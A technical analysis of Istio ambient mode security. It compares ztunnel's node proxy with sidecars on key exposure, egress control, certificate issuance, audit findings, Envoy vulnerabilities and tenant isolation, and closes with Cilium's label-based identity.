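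Ztunnel has a comparable option called egress policies. According to Solo.io's *L4 ztunnel-native egress*, these policies can forward traffic to unregistered destinations unchanged, block it, or send it to a gateway. Ztunnel applies the first matching rule and forwards the traffic unchanged if none matches. An operator can block all unregistered destinations with one rule that covers every address.

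This closes the default path through ztunnel, but traffic can still bypass ztunnel. Ambient Mesh's *Controlling mesh egress* warns that the mesh can't strictly guarantee enforcement, because a workload might not be part of the mesh. Both pages recommend combining egress policies with network policies.

### What happens during restarts

An upgrade replaces the ztunnel on each node. Alauda, a vendor of an Istio-based mesh, describes the default procedure in *The ZTunnel update process*, which handles one node at a time. The new ztunnel starts while the old one is still running and opens its own sockets in every pod on the node. A Linux option lets both processes listen on the same ports, so for a short time either can accept a new connection. The old ztunnel then closes its listening sockets and serves only its existing connections, so the node has a listening ztunnel throughout the procedure.

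However, the old process can't hand over its open connections. Any connection still open when the grace period ends will break, and the application has to reconnect. This may interrupt a database session or a long download, but it doesn't let traffic escape capture.

A ztunnel crash is different because no replacement is ready. The redirection rules remain in each pod, so new TCP connections should go to a port where no process is listening and fail, rather than leave the pod unencrypted. Traffic that the rules don't cover, such as most UDP, doesn't depend on ztunnel and would continue.

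The node agent matters most when a pod starts, because a pod that starts while the agent is missing could lack redirection rules. Since release 1.25, Istio has prevented new pods from starting on a node while the agent restarts or upgrades. Before that, operators had to stop Kubernetes from placing pods on the node during an upgrade.

Pods are harder to protect when the whole node restarts. The Istio plugin can delay a pod only if it is already installed when the pod starts. Istio warns that on a new or restarted node, a pod may occasionally start before the plugin is ready, even if the operator has taken the recommended precautions. The pod has the mesh label, but Istio enforces no policies on it until someone restarts it. This failure affects incoming traffic too, so `payments` could accept connections that its rules should reject. To address this, Istio offers a mode in which it manages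 the node's plugin configuration itself.

Red Hat documented a related failure in OpenShift, its commercial version of Kubernetes. After a node restart, application pods lacked their redirection rules and lost their connections within the mesh. Red Hat's engineers reproduced the fault and traced it to the repair function, which was still off by default. A pod that works normally without its policies is more dangerous than one that loses its connections, because the operator may not notice the problem.

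To check whether a pod's traffic is being captured, an operator can look for the message ztunnel logs when it receives the pod's network namespace, and use standard Linux tools to see whether the three ports are open and the rules are present. The label proves only that someone asked Istio to capture the pod's traffic.

### Network policy as the outer barrier

The cluster's network plugin normally enforces network policies on the node, outside the pod, as Istio's *Ambient and Kubernetes NetworkPolicy* explains. Ambient mode doesn't bypass this enforcement, so a policy still applies if a connection misses ztunnel or the redirection rules are absent. A policy can also block UDP. However, it works only if the plugin supports network policies, and not every plugin does.

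A worked example Istio published in 2026 combines the two layers. A team had moved services from Amazon's cloud to its own data centre, where the network had no internal barriers. The team set up an egress gateway for each Kubernetes namespace and registered the outside hosts its services needed. It wrote a network policy that blocked the application pods' outgoing traffic, except for DNS and the mesh's port 15008. A separate policy allowed only the gateway to reach the internet.

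When a program in this cluster contacts a registered host, ztunnel sends the connection through the gateway. If the host isn't registered, the DNS lookup succeeds but the network policy drops the connection. The policy drops it even if it went through ztunnel, because traffic forwarded by ztunnel still leaves from the application pod's network namespace. The lookup still gets out, so an operator who wants to restrict which names a program can look up needs a separate control on DNS.

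The example policy needs adjustment before use. It allows traffic on port 15008 only to pods in `istio-system`, but the gateway runs in `production`, so the policy would block the tunnels from the application pods to their own gateway.

Solo.io's alpha egress feature needs no separate gateway pods. It sends traffic to outside hosts from ztunnel's network namespace instead of the application pod's. A network policy can then deny the application pods all direct access to outside addresses while ztunnel forwards the connections its rules allow. This makes every node's ztunnel a gateway to the internet. Solo.io doesn't yet support the feature for production.

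Network policies can't replace the mesh's own rules, because they act on less information about the traffic. When `orders` calls `payments` on port 8080, the network plugin handles an encrypted connection to port 15008. An existing policy that allows only port 8080 will block the call as soon as `payments` joins the mesh, so the operator has to add port 15008. But a policy that allows port 15008 can't distinguish a call to port 8080 from a call to an administrative port on the same pod, so ztunnel has to do that after it decrypts the traffic.

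Health checks need an exception too. The kubelet regularly contacts each pod to check that it works, but the kubelet has no mesh identity. Ambient mode gives health-check packets a fixed source address, 169.254.7.127, and exempts them from the mesh's rules. With some network plugins, a strict network policy may block that address and make a healthy pod appear to have failed.

A new policy may also take effect later than the operator expects. *Security Best Practices* warns that, with some network plugins, a policy change leaves existing proxy connections open. If the operator tightens a policy because a pod is behaving suspiciously, the pod's current connections may continue until the operator restarts the proxy.

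## What can a compromised application still do without its key?

Ztunnel can identify the pod that opened a connection, but not which program in the pod opened it or why. If an attacker takes over the application, ztunnel authenticates the attacker's connections as it did the application's. In ambient mode, the attacker can't copy the pod's mesh key, but can use it through ztunnel for as long as they control the pod.

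An attacker who compromises an application in ambient mode can still impersonate it, because the service at the other end can't distinguish hostile code behind ztunnel from the real application. Some descriptions of ambient mode cover only key theft. Solo.io's *How ambient mesh challenges the security gaps in sidecar workloads*, for example, claims that an attacker who breaches an ambient pod finds no mesh keys, whereas a sidecar could leak its certificates and let the attacker impersonate the application. This is right about theft, but impersonation is possible in both layouts. They differ in where the attacker can do it from, and for how long.

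### Istio's model of a compromised pod

Istio's *Security Model* assumes that an attacker can run any code in a compromised component. With a sidecar, the application and the proxy share one trust boundary, so Istio doesn't rely on any barrier between them. For example, Envoy's debugging interface on port 15000 is closed to the rest of the network but open to every program in the pod. Istio warns that a compromised application may tamper with the proxy through this interface or by other routes, and may copy the private key. It doesn't explain how the attacker would extract the key, and the separation between containers may make this harder, but it tells operators to assume that whoever controls the application also controls the sidecar.

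An attacker who controls the sidecar can also remove the rules that protect the pod itself. Suppose only a `dashboard` service may call a `reports` pod. An attacker inside the `reports` pod can make its sidecar accept calls from anyone. They can't do the same to another service's sidecar, because it runs in a different pod.

In ambient mode, ztunnel has its own trust boundary. A compromised application can send any traffic, but ztunnel still determines how to handle it and applies the rules for incoming connections, provided the application can't change the rules that redirect its traffic. The application also can't make ztunnel sign data the attacker chooses.

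Attackers can run code in a pod without exploiting a software bug. According to *Securing Istio*, researchers at the security company Wiz ran their own code on SAP's AI Core platform through legitimate training jobs. From there they took over other services and reached customers' private files and cloud credentials.

### Example: a reporting pod and a billing service

Suppose `reports` produces a weekly revenue summary from the invoices in a `billing` service. `billing` serves invoices and accepts refund requests on the same port, 8080. The operator's rule lets the `reports` identity connect to that port. At noon, an attacker exploits a bug in a spreadsheet library and takes over the `reports` pod. The operator notices an hour later and deletes the pod.

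| | Sidecar | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| While the pod runs | The attacker can call `billing` as `reports` and copy the key | The attacker can call `billing` as `reports` but can't copy the key |
| From another machine | The attacker can connect directly with the copied key | The attacker has to relay each request through the pod |
| After the operator deletes the pod | The copied key works until its certificate expires, or longer if the attacker renews it | The attacker can no longer connect as `reports` |

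Between noon and one o'clock, the layout makes little difference to `billing`. The attacker can download every invoice that `billing` will give to `reports`. They can also issue refunds if `billing` trusts any caller that the mesh lets through.

In ambient mode, an attacker can still work from another machine while the pod runs, but it is harder. The attacker sends instructions to the hostile code in `reports`, which calls `billing` and returns the responses. This relay needs a way out of the cluster, so the egress restrictions described earlier can block it. An attacker with a copied key doesn't need the relay and can call `billing` from any machine that can reach it over the network.

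The largest difference comes after the pod is deleted at one o'clock. In ambient mode, the deletion removes the network namespace through which the attacker reached ztunnel. With a sidecar, the copied key still works. The sidecar's certificate normally lasts 24 hours, like ztunnel's, and in an older copy of Istio's code kept by the Apache Software Foundation, the sidecar's agent renews it halfway through. A key copied at noon therefore works until at least midnight.

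An attacker who has copied a key may be able to keep impersonating the application long after its certificate expires, because Istio's certificate authority accepts an existing mesh certificate as proof of identity in place of a token. The requester can also ask for a lifetime for the new certificate. Istio's *pilot-discovery*, the reference for istiod's settings, gives a maximum of 2,160 hours (90 days). Under these settings, an attacker who can also reach istiod over the network could apparently exchange a certificate with a few hours left for one that lasts three months.

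An operator can lower that maximum. The operator may also be able to revoke the certificate, but Solo.io's *Istiod environment variables* describes Istio's revocation list as a feature for a plugged-in CA, one that the operator supplies. The quickest remedy is to remove `reports` from the rule that protects `billing`. This blocks the copied key from `billing` however long its certificate lasts, but it also blocks every legitimate `reports` pod until the operator moves them to a new service account.

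Deleting the pod doesn't undo what the attacker has already done, in either layout. The refunds remain, and the attacker still has the downloaded invoices and any passwords or tokens found in them. Kubernetes will normally start a replacement pod from the same image, with the same bug in its spreadsheet library, so the attacker may be able to return.

### Can the pod request its own certificate?

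If the attacker could obtain a certificate for `reports` from istiod using a new key pair, they would not need to steal the old key, and ambient mode would lose its advantage. Istio's statements on whether this is possible seem to conflict. It warns that a pod may have access to its service account token, which would let an attacker compromise the entire service account, but it also states that an ambient pod has no service account token for requesting a mesh certificate.

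Both can be true because they concern different tokens. *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains that Kubernetes mounts a token into each pod by default so that the application can contact the Kubernetes API server, the cluster's central control interface. This token's audience, the service meant to accept it, is the API server, while Istio's certificate authority requires the audience `istio-ca`. In the sidecar layout, the proxy normally has a second token with that audience. An ambient pod doesn't need one because ztunnel presents its own token.

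Istio began to require the `istio-ca` audience in release 1.3 because older Kubernetes tokens had no audience or expiry date, and Kubernetes mounted them in every pod with no way to opt out.

Istio's claim therefore holds with the default settings, but an operator can break it in several ways:

- The certificate authority can accept a list of audiences, and a token needs to match only one of them. In *JWT first party/third party*, a thread on Istio's forum, a user posted a configuration for Istio 1.13.2 that listed both `istio-ca` and the API server's own audience. With that configuration, the default token in any pod would match.
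- The API server can put `istio-ca` in the default tokens. F5's *Configuring Third Party Token Projection* tells operators of some clusters to add `istio-ca` to the API server's own audiences. Kubernetes gives those audiences to any token for which nobody requested others, so the default tokens would then name `istio-ca` as well.
- Istio has an installation option, `first-party-jwt`, under which proxies identify themselves with the default token, so the certificate authority has to accept it. In the code kept by Apache, an empty audience list leads to a check for these tokens. OpenShift Service Mesh 2.5.1 used them by default, and the developers closed a request to change this, Red Hat's *change spec.security.identity.type default from FirstParty to ThirdParty*, as "Won't Do".
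- A pod's own specification can request an extra token for any audience, including `istio-ca`. A specification left over from another tool could contain such a request.

The default token may also help the attacker indirectly. It lets them authenticate to the API server as `reports`, with whatever permissions the operator has given that account. If the account can create service account tokens, the attacker can request one for `istio-ca`. If it can create pods, the attacker can start one that mounts such a token, possibly under a different account in the same Kubernetes namespace. Istio also warns about accounts that can change its routing configuration, since an attacker could use one to divert or drop traffic between other services.

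A reporting program rarely needs any of these permissions, and many programs never contact the API server. For programs that don't, the operator can set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on the service account or on the pod, and Kubernetes won't mount the default token. If the two settings differ, the pod's takes precedence, so an operator who changes only the account should check that no pod overrides it.

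If the pod still has its default token, deleting the pod limits how long an attacker can use that token. Kubernetes revokes it 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time, which already includes any grace period for shutting down. Istio's certificate authority asks the API server to verify tokens, so it should reject a revoked one. An outside service that checks only the signature and expiry date might accept the token until it expires, and the sample token in the Kubernetes guide expires a year after issue. Kubernetes versions before 1.22 automatically created long-term tokens, and operators can still create tokens that never expire. An attacker who finds one of those can keep using it after the pod is deleted.

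### What a layer 4 rule can restrict

Without access rules, the attacker in `reports` could connect to every service in the mesh. Istio recommends that operators deny all traffic by default and then allow specific connections. If an operator forgets an allow rule, a legitimate connection fails and somebody notices, but if traffic were allowed by default, a forgotten deny rule could leave a service open for years.

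In a mesh of 40 services where `reports` needs only `billing`, a default-deny policy limits an attacker who compromises `reports` to calling one service instead of 39. The restriction applies both to requests through ztunnel and to connections made with a copied key, because the receiving proxy enforces it. The policy has to cover every destination, because an Istio authorization policy can't restrict the outgoing calls `reports` makes.

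Inside an allowed connection, a layer 4 rule can't distinguish between requests to read one invoice, read all of them, or issue a refund. Ztunnel's log includes the amount of data, so an operator might notice a download of 50,000 invoices, but a fraudulent refund request is no larger than an ordinary request.

The designers of `billing` can make layer 4 rules more useful by moving refunds to a separate port. The operator can then admit `reports` to port 8080 and only the customer service application to port 8081. If both functions must share a port, the operator needs a waypoint to limit `reports` to reading from `/invoices`.

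Layer 7 rules require the proxy to interpret data that an attacker can control, according to *Service Mesh Proxy Models for Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli, Butcher and Callaghan, 2024), a draft from the US standards institute NIST. Istio gives the example of a rule that blocks the path `/data/secret`. A request for `/data//secret`, with an extra slash, doesn't match the rule, but many applications treat the two paths as the same and return the secret. Istio therefore recommends rules that list the permitted paths. If the proxy and the application then interpret a path differently, the request is usually rejected.

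Even a correct layer 7 rule lets the attacker misuse the requests that `reports` legitimately makes. If the weekly summary needs every customer's invoices, the attacker can read them too. To reduce that exposure, the developers of `billing` would have to give `reports` less data, for example weekly totals instead of individual invoices.

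## What is exposed if the shared node proxy is compromised?

The protection described so far holds only while ztunnel is not compromised. Ztunnel keeps the private keys of every ambient pod on its node, and any hostile program there can send it traffic. If the attacker in `reports` exploits a flaw to run code inside ztunnel, they get the keys of every other ambient pod on the node, including those of other teams or customers. Istio's *Layer 4 Networking & mTLS with Ztunnel* calls the design multi-tenant for this reason, and contrasts it with sidecars, where each pod has its own proxy.

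### What each compromise exposes

The table shows how many mesh keys an attacker can copy after taking over one component on a hypothetical node with 30 application pods, each under its own service account.

| Compromised component | Sidecar layout | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| One application | 1 key, the application's own | No key, but the attacker can use the application's identity while the pod runs |
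| One sidecar | 1 key | Has no sidecars |
| Ztunnel | Has no ztunnel | 30 keys |
| One waypoint | Has no waypoints | 1 key, the waypoint's own |
| The whole node | 30 keys | 30 keys, plus the key of any waypoint on the node |

The last row is almost the same in both layouts. Whoever controls a node controls every process on it, so Istio assumes that they control the sidecars, ztunnel and waypoints there, and istiod if it runs on that node. Istiod would be the worst loss, because it can issue a certificate for any identity in the mesh.

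The certificate authority's node check limits a compromised ztunnel to 30 keys instead of every key in the mesh. The damage can still spread beyond the node. If `billing` runs on ten nodes, an attacker can use the key from one ztunnel to impersonate `billing` everywhere until the certificate expires. On the compromised node, the attacker can also ignore the access rules and let anyone connect to any of the 30 pods.

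An attacker who compromises a waypoint can read, change or drop all the traffic for the services it serves. The compromise exposes only one key, but the Istio project's conclusion that the attacker can't impersonate the applications behind the waypoint holds only for the use of their keys. The attacker can still answer a request meant for `billing` with invented invoices. They can also send their own requests to `billing`, which relies on the waypoint to check the original caller. If the operator keeps API credentials in the waypoint, the attacker gets those as well.

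### What ztunnel's Linux privileges add

A sidecar itself runs without special privileges, and its setup container exits before the application starts. Ztunnel has three Linux capabilities for as long as it runs:

| Capability | What it allows | What an attacker inside ztunnel could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| NET_ADMIN | Changing firewall rules and routes | Divert a pod's traffic or remove its redirection rules |
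| NET_RAW | Opening raw sockets, which read and write whole packets | Record traffic or forge packets |
| SYS_ADMIN | A wide range of administrative operations, including entering another network namespace | Apply the other two capabilities inside any ambient pod's network namespace, and perhaps escape from the container |

The descriptions of the first two capabilities come from NGINX, whose own mesh used them in its setup container. According to Istio, the attacker would control the node's networking, but these privileges end at the node. Istio also says ztunnel has no permissions in the Kubernetes API, so the attacker can't use its account to read secrets or start pods.

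An attacker who compromises ztunnel may also gain the access listed in the node row, because ztunnel has SYS_ADMIN. This capability covers so many operations that an attacker can often use it to break out of a container, although Kubernetes security profiles can block some of the known methods. An attacker who stays inside ztunnel can read the unencrypted requests that pass between pods, but not requests the application has already encrypted for an outside service. An attacker who escapes to the node can read the files and memory of every pod on it, including the card processor's key in `payments`.

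Other shared components on the node have as much power as ztunnel. Jackson and colleagues tell operators to protect ztunnel as they protect the kubelet, the network plugin's agents and the Linux kernel, all of which are also present on a node with sidecars. Istio's node agent, which has the same three capabilities as ztunnel, is optional with sidecars but required in ambient mode. Moving from sidecars to ambient mode therefore adds one or two privileged programs to each node, depending on whether the agent was already installed.

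### A simple model of the exchange

This example illustrates the tradeoff for an operator but doesn't estimate real risk. A node runs N pods with separate service accounts, and h of the pods are hostile. With sidecars, under Istio's worst-case assumption, each hostile pod can copy its own key, so the attackers get h keys, none of which belongs to another tenant.

With a node proxy, the hostile pods get no keys unless they compromise the proxy. If they do, they get all N keys, of which N − h belong to other tenants. Let q be the probability that they compromise the proxy before the operator removes them. The expected number of exposed keys is then qN, and the expected number of other tenants' keys exposed is q(N − h).

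The two layouts expose the same expected number of keys when qN = h, which means q = h/N. For 30 pods with 3 hostile ones, this is 10%:

| q | Expected keys exposed with sidecars | Expected keys exposed with a node proxy | Other tenants' share of the node proxy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 3 | 9 | 8.1 |

Counting all keys equally understates the risk of the node proxy. A hostile pod gains little from a copy of its own key, since it can already use that identity, but another tenant's key gives it new access. If an operator considers losing another tenant's key w times as bad as losing the hostile pod's own, the layouts break even at q = h/(h + w(N − h)). With w = 10 in the same example, the break-even point falls from 10% to about 1.1%. For an operator who cares only about the other tenants, sidecars are better at any q above zero.

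The averages also don't show how the losses are distributed. Every node normally runs the same version of ztunnel, so an exploit that works on one node probably works on all of them. In a cluster of 100 such nodes with 3 hostile pods on each, sidecars expose 300 keys. With q at 1%, the node proxies most likely expose none, but they have a 1% chance of exposing all 3,000.

The comparison also favours sidecars by leaving out kernel attacks. Hostile code in an ordinary container can attack the Linux kernel directly, and if it succeeds, it gets every key on the node in either layout. Suppose the chance of this is 5%, the chance of compromising ztunnel (q) is 1%, and the two are independent. The expected number of other tenants' keys exposed is then 1.35 with sidecars and about 1.61 with ztunnel. The choice of proxy matters less as container isolation gets weaker.

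Nobody has measured q for ztunnel.

### Keeping hostile pods on their own nodes

An operator can remove most of the risk to other tenants, without knowing q, by keeping hostile pods on separate nodes. On those nodes N = h, so a compromised ztunnel has no other tenants' keys to expose. The node check stops it from requesting keys for tenants on other nodes.

In Kubernetes, an operator can taint a group of nodes to keep out every pod without a matching toleration, and use a node selector to confine the untrusted pods to that group. Both are needed because the taint keeps trusted pods off those nodes but doesn't stop an untrusted pod from running elsewhere. The untrusted tenant must not be able to edit either setting.

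Some trusted programs usually remain, such as log collectors and monitoring agents, which run on every node, often with a toleration for every taint. If they are in the ambient mesh, ztunnel holds their keys too. The operator can leave them out of the mesh or give their service accounts very little access. Waypoints, egress gateways and istiod should run on other nodes.

Running untrusted programs on separate nodes protects the trusted programs, but it doesn't protect untrusted customers from one another. If 30 customers each run one pod on a node reserved for untrusted programs, any customer who compromises ztunnel gets the keys of the other 29. To prevent this, the operator needs separate nodes for each customer, and loses part of the saving from sharing machines.

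### The audit of ztunnel

*Istio Ztunnel Security Assessment Summary* (Franco and Alws, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how hard ztunnel is to break. Franco and Alws, consultants at the security company Trail of Bits, each spent the week of 9 to 13 December 2024 reviewing the code. According to OSTIF, the non-profit that organised the work, it was the first audit specifically of ztunnel. Istio published the results in April 2025.

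Franco and Alws read the code for layer 4 access rules, incoming connections, TLS and certificate management by hand, and ran automated tools over the rest. They found no significant flaw that could affect confidentiality or integrity. Their three findings concern the way the developers maintain and test the program:

- **Medium severity:** The developers had no automatic process for updating vulnerable dependencies, the outside code libraries that ztunnel uses. A scan found three known vulnerabilities in them. One, in the TLS library rustls, could let a remote party trigger a panic, the Rust term for an error that halts the running code.
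- **Informational:** The tests didn't cover some of the code that handles errors. The auditors used a tool that makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether its tests fail. The tests missed 418 of 1,841 changes, or about 23%.
- **Informational:** Nobody had fuzz tested the library that ztunnel used to parse the HTTP `Forwarded` header. Fuzz testing feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to find crashes.

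The third finding shows that ztunnel does some layer 7 work. It has to parse the HTTP CONNECT request that opens each tunnel, including its headers. A hostile program that can reach port 15008 with a valid certificate controls some of this input.

The developers replaced the header library with their own parser and fuzz tested it. They also automated dependency updates and replaced two abandoned libraries. Box (2025), in *Istio publishes results of ztunnel security audit*, adds that the changes the tests missed were in test code or in code that doesn't affect correctness. Some look more significant, such as one that emptied a routine named `reconcile` in the code that tracks the node's pods. A missed change isn't a bug, but it means the tests might not catch a real mistake in the same place.

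Box also writes that there was no suggestion that an attacker could reach the vulnerable code in the dependencies. Franco and Alws more cautiously state that they did not fully investigate whether ztunnel could reach it.

The exclusions matter especially for hostile pods. The auditors left out ztunnel's raw socket code and all the code in Istio's main repository that works with ztunnel. That repository contains the certificate authority, its node check, and the node agent, where Istio 1.31 later fixed the bug that could make ztunnel use the wrong pod's identity. Istio had commissioned broader audits in 2020 and 2023, but both came before the developers moved the redirection rules into the pods.

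By comparison, the work for 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024) on Linkerd, a competing mesh that uses sidecars, took 28 working days. It covered the whole platform, so the two figures don't show which proxy was examined more closely. If an audit of two engineer-weeks finds no exploitable flaw, that is a reason to lower the estimate of q, but it can't establish that q is below the 1% or 10% in the model.

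### Flaws in Envoy in 2026

Envoy, the proxy in Istio's sidecars and in most waypoints, has a much longer public record of security flaws. Istio's *Security Bulletins* lists the project's disclosures since 2019, and most of the recent entries concern Envoy. Each flaw normally has a severity score out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies it publicly.

Istio numbered six bulletins between March 2026 and the summer. In the first, Istio (2026) reported five flaws in Envoy. On 24 June, Istio (2026) reported another 15, and in the sixth bulletin, Istio (2026) added 13. Of those last 13, 12 involve the handling of HTTP requests or connections. The other is in a web page that displays Envoy's statistics. Four examples show the range:

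| Flaw | Score | Fault in Envoy | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26308 | 7.5 | It joined several values of the same header before checking them | A request gets past an access rule |
| CVE-2026-73553 | 7.5 | With one optional setting, it didn't match `/admin;x` to a rule for `/admin` | A request reaches a protected page |
| CVE-2026-73550 | 7.5 | It didn't count duplicate `Host` headers towards its size limits | A client exhausts the proxy's memory |
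| CVE-2026-73548 | 7.5 | It mishandled data sent before a server had accepted a change of protocol | A client contaminates another user's response |

The last flaw depends on the proxy sending requests from several clients over one connection to the server, which it does to save time. A client can ask to upgrade its connection from HTTP to another protocol, and may start sending data before the server agrees. Envoy could leave this data on the shared connection. The server may then read it as the start of a new request, so that a later client receives a response to something the attacker wrote. The attacker can do this without running code in Envoy or copying a key.

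In a sidecar on the calling side, the clients that share such a connection usually belong to one application, but a sidecar on the receiving side can serve many callers. A waypoint handles traffic for multiple callers and services. In 2022, when Istio planned a separate waypoint for each identity, Jackson and colleagues argued against mixing tenants at layer 7, warning that it could lead to "total proxy compromise at worst". Istio has since allowed one waypoint to serve many workloads, and operators who want the original separation must configure it.

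These flaws support the case for leaving layer 7 out of the node proxy. A mesh that needs only encryption and layer 4 rules can avoid all 33 by running without Envoy. But a mesh that needs HTTP rules still runs Envoy in its waypoints, and some of the flaws are in tasks that any mesh proxy has to do. For example, CVE-2026-47778 could make Envoy accept a certificate with a zero byte hidden in its name, and ztunnel also has to check names in certificates.

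None of the 33 descriptions mentions an attacker running code in Envoy or copying its private key. Most of the flaws let an attacker crash the proxy, exhaust its memory or bypass a rule. Several are use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Attackers have used such bugs to run code in other software. The record therefore shows many flaws in layer 7 code, but it provides no rate of key theft to compare with q.

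### Advisories that name ztunnel

None of Istio's six bulletins from 2026 attributes a flaw to ztunnel, and none of its bulletin titles since 2019 names it. The advisories that do name ztunnel come from companies that repackage it and concern its dependencies. Chainguard's *CGA-5cwv-9642-5mm9* traces a 2026 flaw in one ztunnel package to its OpenSSL library, and rates the effect on confidentiality and availability as low. In April, CleanStart (2026) listed 11 upstream advisories that affected its ztunnel package before version 1.27.6-r1.

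One of those 11 involves a library that reads structured data and can crash on certain input. According to Chainguard's *CGA-h7w8-7pp2-x2vv*, the flaw stayed open in its ztunnel 1.25 package because a performance-profiling tool inside ztunnel required an old version of the library. A hostile pod may have no way to reach that tool, but the advisory doesn't address this.

Ztunnel's clean record is harder to interpret because ztunnel has been generally available only since November 2024, while Envoy has been under heavy scrutiny for years. The six bulletins also omit some relevant faults, such as the identity mix-up that Istio fixed in release 1.31.

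### The case for sidecars

The best-known argument against shared proxies comes from the makers of Linkerd. Linkerd 1.x ran one proxy per machine, and version 2 moved to sidecars. In *eBPF, sidecars, and the future of the service mesh*, Morgan (2022) attributes the change to operational and security problems. Morgan co-created Linkerd and runs Buoyant, the company that sells it, and acknowledges the bias.

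Morgan points out that Linux kernel developers have spent decades isolating programs that don't trust each other, and that containers build on this work. A sidecar runs inside one pod and holds only that pod's key, so the kernel isolates each tenant's proxy from the others. A shared proxy puts all the tenants in one process and has to keep them apart with its own code, so any vulnerability in that code could leak every key. Morgan also warns that a pod could use the proxy as a confused deputy without breaking into it. Flynn (2025), in *Sidecars or Sharing*, repeats the argument after ambient mode's general release, noting that a compromised shared proxy can expose many identities, while a compromised sidecar exposes one.

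Replying for Istio, Jackson and colleagues consider a serious flaw less likely in ztunnel than in a sidecar, because ztunnel handles only layer 4. They also dispute that a sidecar contains the damage, since every pod runs the same Envoy and so they all share its flaws.

The second point adds a case that the model left out, in which `reports` can exploit a flaw in any Envoy it can connect to. It takes over the sidecar of `billing`, copies the key, and does the same to the next service, so sidecars also expose other tenants' keys across the whole cluster. But Istio's reply applies equally to ztunnel, which runs the same code on every node and accepts connections from other nodes on port 15008. An attacker with a reliable remote exploit for ztunnel would get all the keys held on a node from each takeover, instead of one key. The possibility of repeated attacks therefore doesn't favour either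 layout, and the comparison again depends on which program is more likely to have such a flaw.

What is exposed depends on the proxy as well as the layout. Greg Otto, who ran cloud services at Comcast, made Istio's argument as a customer in an interview with TechTarget. He said that most of Envoy's critical flaws were at layer 7, and that he didn't want to carry that code where he had no use for it. Morgan's answer was to drop Envoy and keep the sidecars. Like ztunnel, Linkerd's sidecar is a small proxy written in Rust, but it also handles layer 7. A layer 4 sidecar in Rust would hold only one key and have less code, but every pod would have to run one.

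*C8s* (2026), which describes a Kubernetes system for confidential computing, doesn't follow the Linkerd view. It allows either sidecars or a shared proxy and expects most operators to choose the shared proxy. The reasons are operational, mainly that a shared proxy avoids adding a container to every customer's pod. The paper suggests sidecars for clusters whose pods come and go very quickly, because a shared proxy there has to manage a constantly changing set of certificates.

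### Denial of service between tenants

A hostile pod can also harm other pods on its node without stealing anything. All the ambient pods on a node share one ztunnel, so they compete for its processor time, memory and connections. Morgan calls this the noisy neighbour problem and points out that the proxy itself has to divide its resources fairly. *Hermes* (2024), a design for networks of shared proxies, assumes that other tenants may attack by trying to exhaust those resources, and requires the operator to limit each tenant's use.

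Kubernetes' ordinary resource limits don't stop one pod from exhausting the memory ztunnel shares among all the pods on a node. With sidecars, an operator can set a memory limit for each proxy, and a pod that floods its own proxy mainly harms itself. A memory limit on ztunnel caps only the total for all its pods. On a node with 30 pods, if one hostile pod opens connections until ztunnel exceeds the limit, the kernel kills the process and the other 29 pods lose their connections too. New connections fail until ztunnel restarts, and then the attacker can repeat the attack.

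A bug that crashes ztunnel would have the same effect with much less traffic. The auditors' examples of how an attacker might exploit the two informational findings both end in a remote panic, so on present evidence a crash is a more concrete threat than key theft. Buoyant's *Linkerd vs Istio Ambient Mode* (2026) favours the company's own product, but it is correct that a ztunnel failure affects every tenant on the node, while the failure of one Linkerd proxy affects one pod. Keeping hostile programs on their own nodes helps here as well, because the trusted programs then use a different ztunnel.

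Waypoints have the same weakness. An attacker who exhausts a waypoint's memory, for example with the duplicate `Host` headers in the table above, cuts off traffic to every service behind it, whichever nodes those services run on.

Tenants share the control plane, istiod, in both layouts, so sidecars don't help against an attack on it. Istio's sixth bulletin of 2026 describes an attack in which a user who could create an EnvoyFilter configuration object in a single Kubernetes namespace could include an enormous search pattern in it. Istiod would use so much memory and processor time on the pattern that it might crash, and the cluster would then reject changes to the mesh's configuration in every namespace. Insinuator reports a related problem from earlier that year, in which a tenant with permission to write routing rules could intercept other tenants' traffic. Both attacks need permission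 to edit Istio's configuration, which an operator has no reason to give an untrusted program.

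## How do Cilium and other node-level designs establish identity?

Ztunnel proves a pod's identity by signing a TLS handshake with that pod's private key. A node can also identify its pods without any key, because every packet they send passes through its kernel, which can determine the sender. Cilium, an open-source network plugin for Kubernetes, works this way by default. Its developers later added cryptographic identity, first through handshakes between programs on the nodes and then, in 2026, by adopting Istio's ztunnel.

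### A number derived from labels

A Kubernetes label is a name and a value attached to a pod, such as `app=orders`. Cilium assigns a number to each distinct set of labels and calls this number an identity. According to Cilium's *Terminology*, all pods with the same relevant labels share one identity, whichever nodes they run on, and a pod's identity changes if those labels change. Cilium's *Limiting Identity-Relevant Labels* explains that all labels are relevant by default except some that Kubernetes itself uses.

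Sample output in *Exploring Cilium Layer 7 Capabilities Compared to Istio* shows that the labels can include the pod's namespace and service account. Cilium can distinguish two pods that share a service account if another label differs, which Istio can't do with a SPIFFE ID. But anyone who can create pods in a namespace can normally choose the pods' labels. An attacker with that permission in the shop's namespace could start a pod with the labels and service account of `orders`, and Cilium would give it the `orders` identity.

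Many network plugins translate labels into lists of pod addresses and write firewall rules for those addresses. *Key Goals for Cilium’s Identity solution* (2021) emphasises that Cilium writes its rules for identity numbers instead. Cilium still has to find the number for each packet, so every node keeps a map from network addresses to identities. The Cilium agent, a program on each node, updates this map with information from the Kubernetes API server.

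Cilium enforces its policies with eBPF programs, which the Linux kernel runs at fixed points in a packet's path, such as when the network driver first receives it. Before loading a program, the kernel checks it for unsafe uses of memory. Rice (2023), writing for the Cilium project, reports that a security review by Ada Logics found 22 issues in Cilium, but none in its policy enforcement.

Suppose the `orders` identity is 21001 and the `payments` identity is 21002. In Cilium's default network mode, a packet from `orders` to `payments` goes like this:

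1. An eBPF program on node-1 confirms that the packet's source address, 10.0.1.11, belongs to the pod that sent it.
2. The program looks up the destination, 10.0.2.21, in the node's map. It finds 21002 and applies any rule about outgoing traffic from `orders`.
3. Node-1 wraps the packet in a second packet addressed to node-2, using a protocol called VXLAN. It writes the number 21001 into the outer packet's header.
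4. An eBPF program on node-2 reads the number and checks whether `payments` accepts connections from 21001. If so, it delivers the original packet.

Some clusters use native routing, in which packets cross the network without the outer packet. Node-2 then has to look up the sender's address in its own map.

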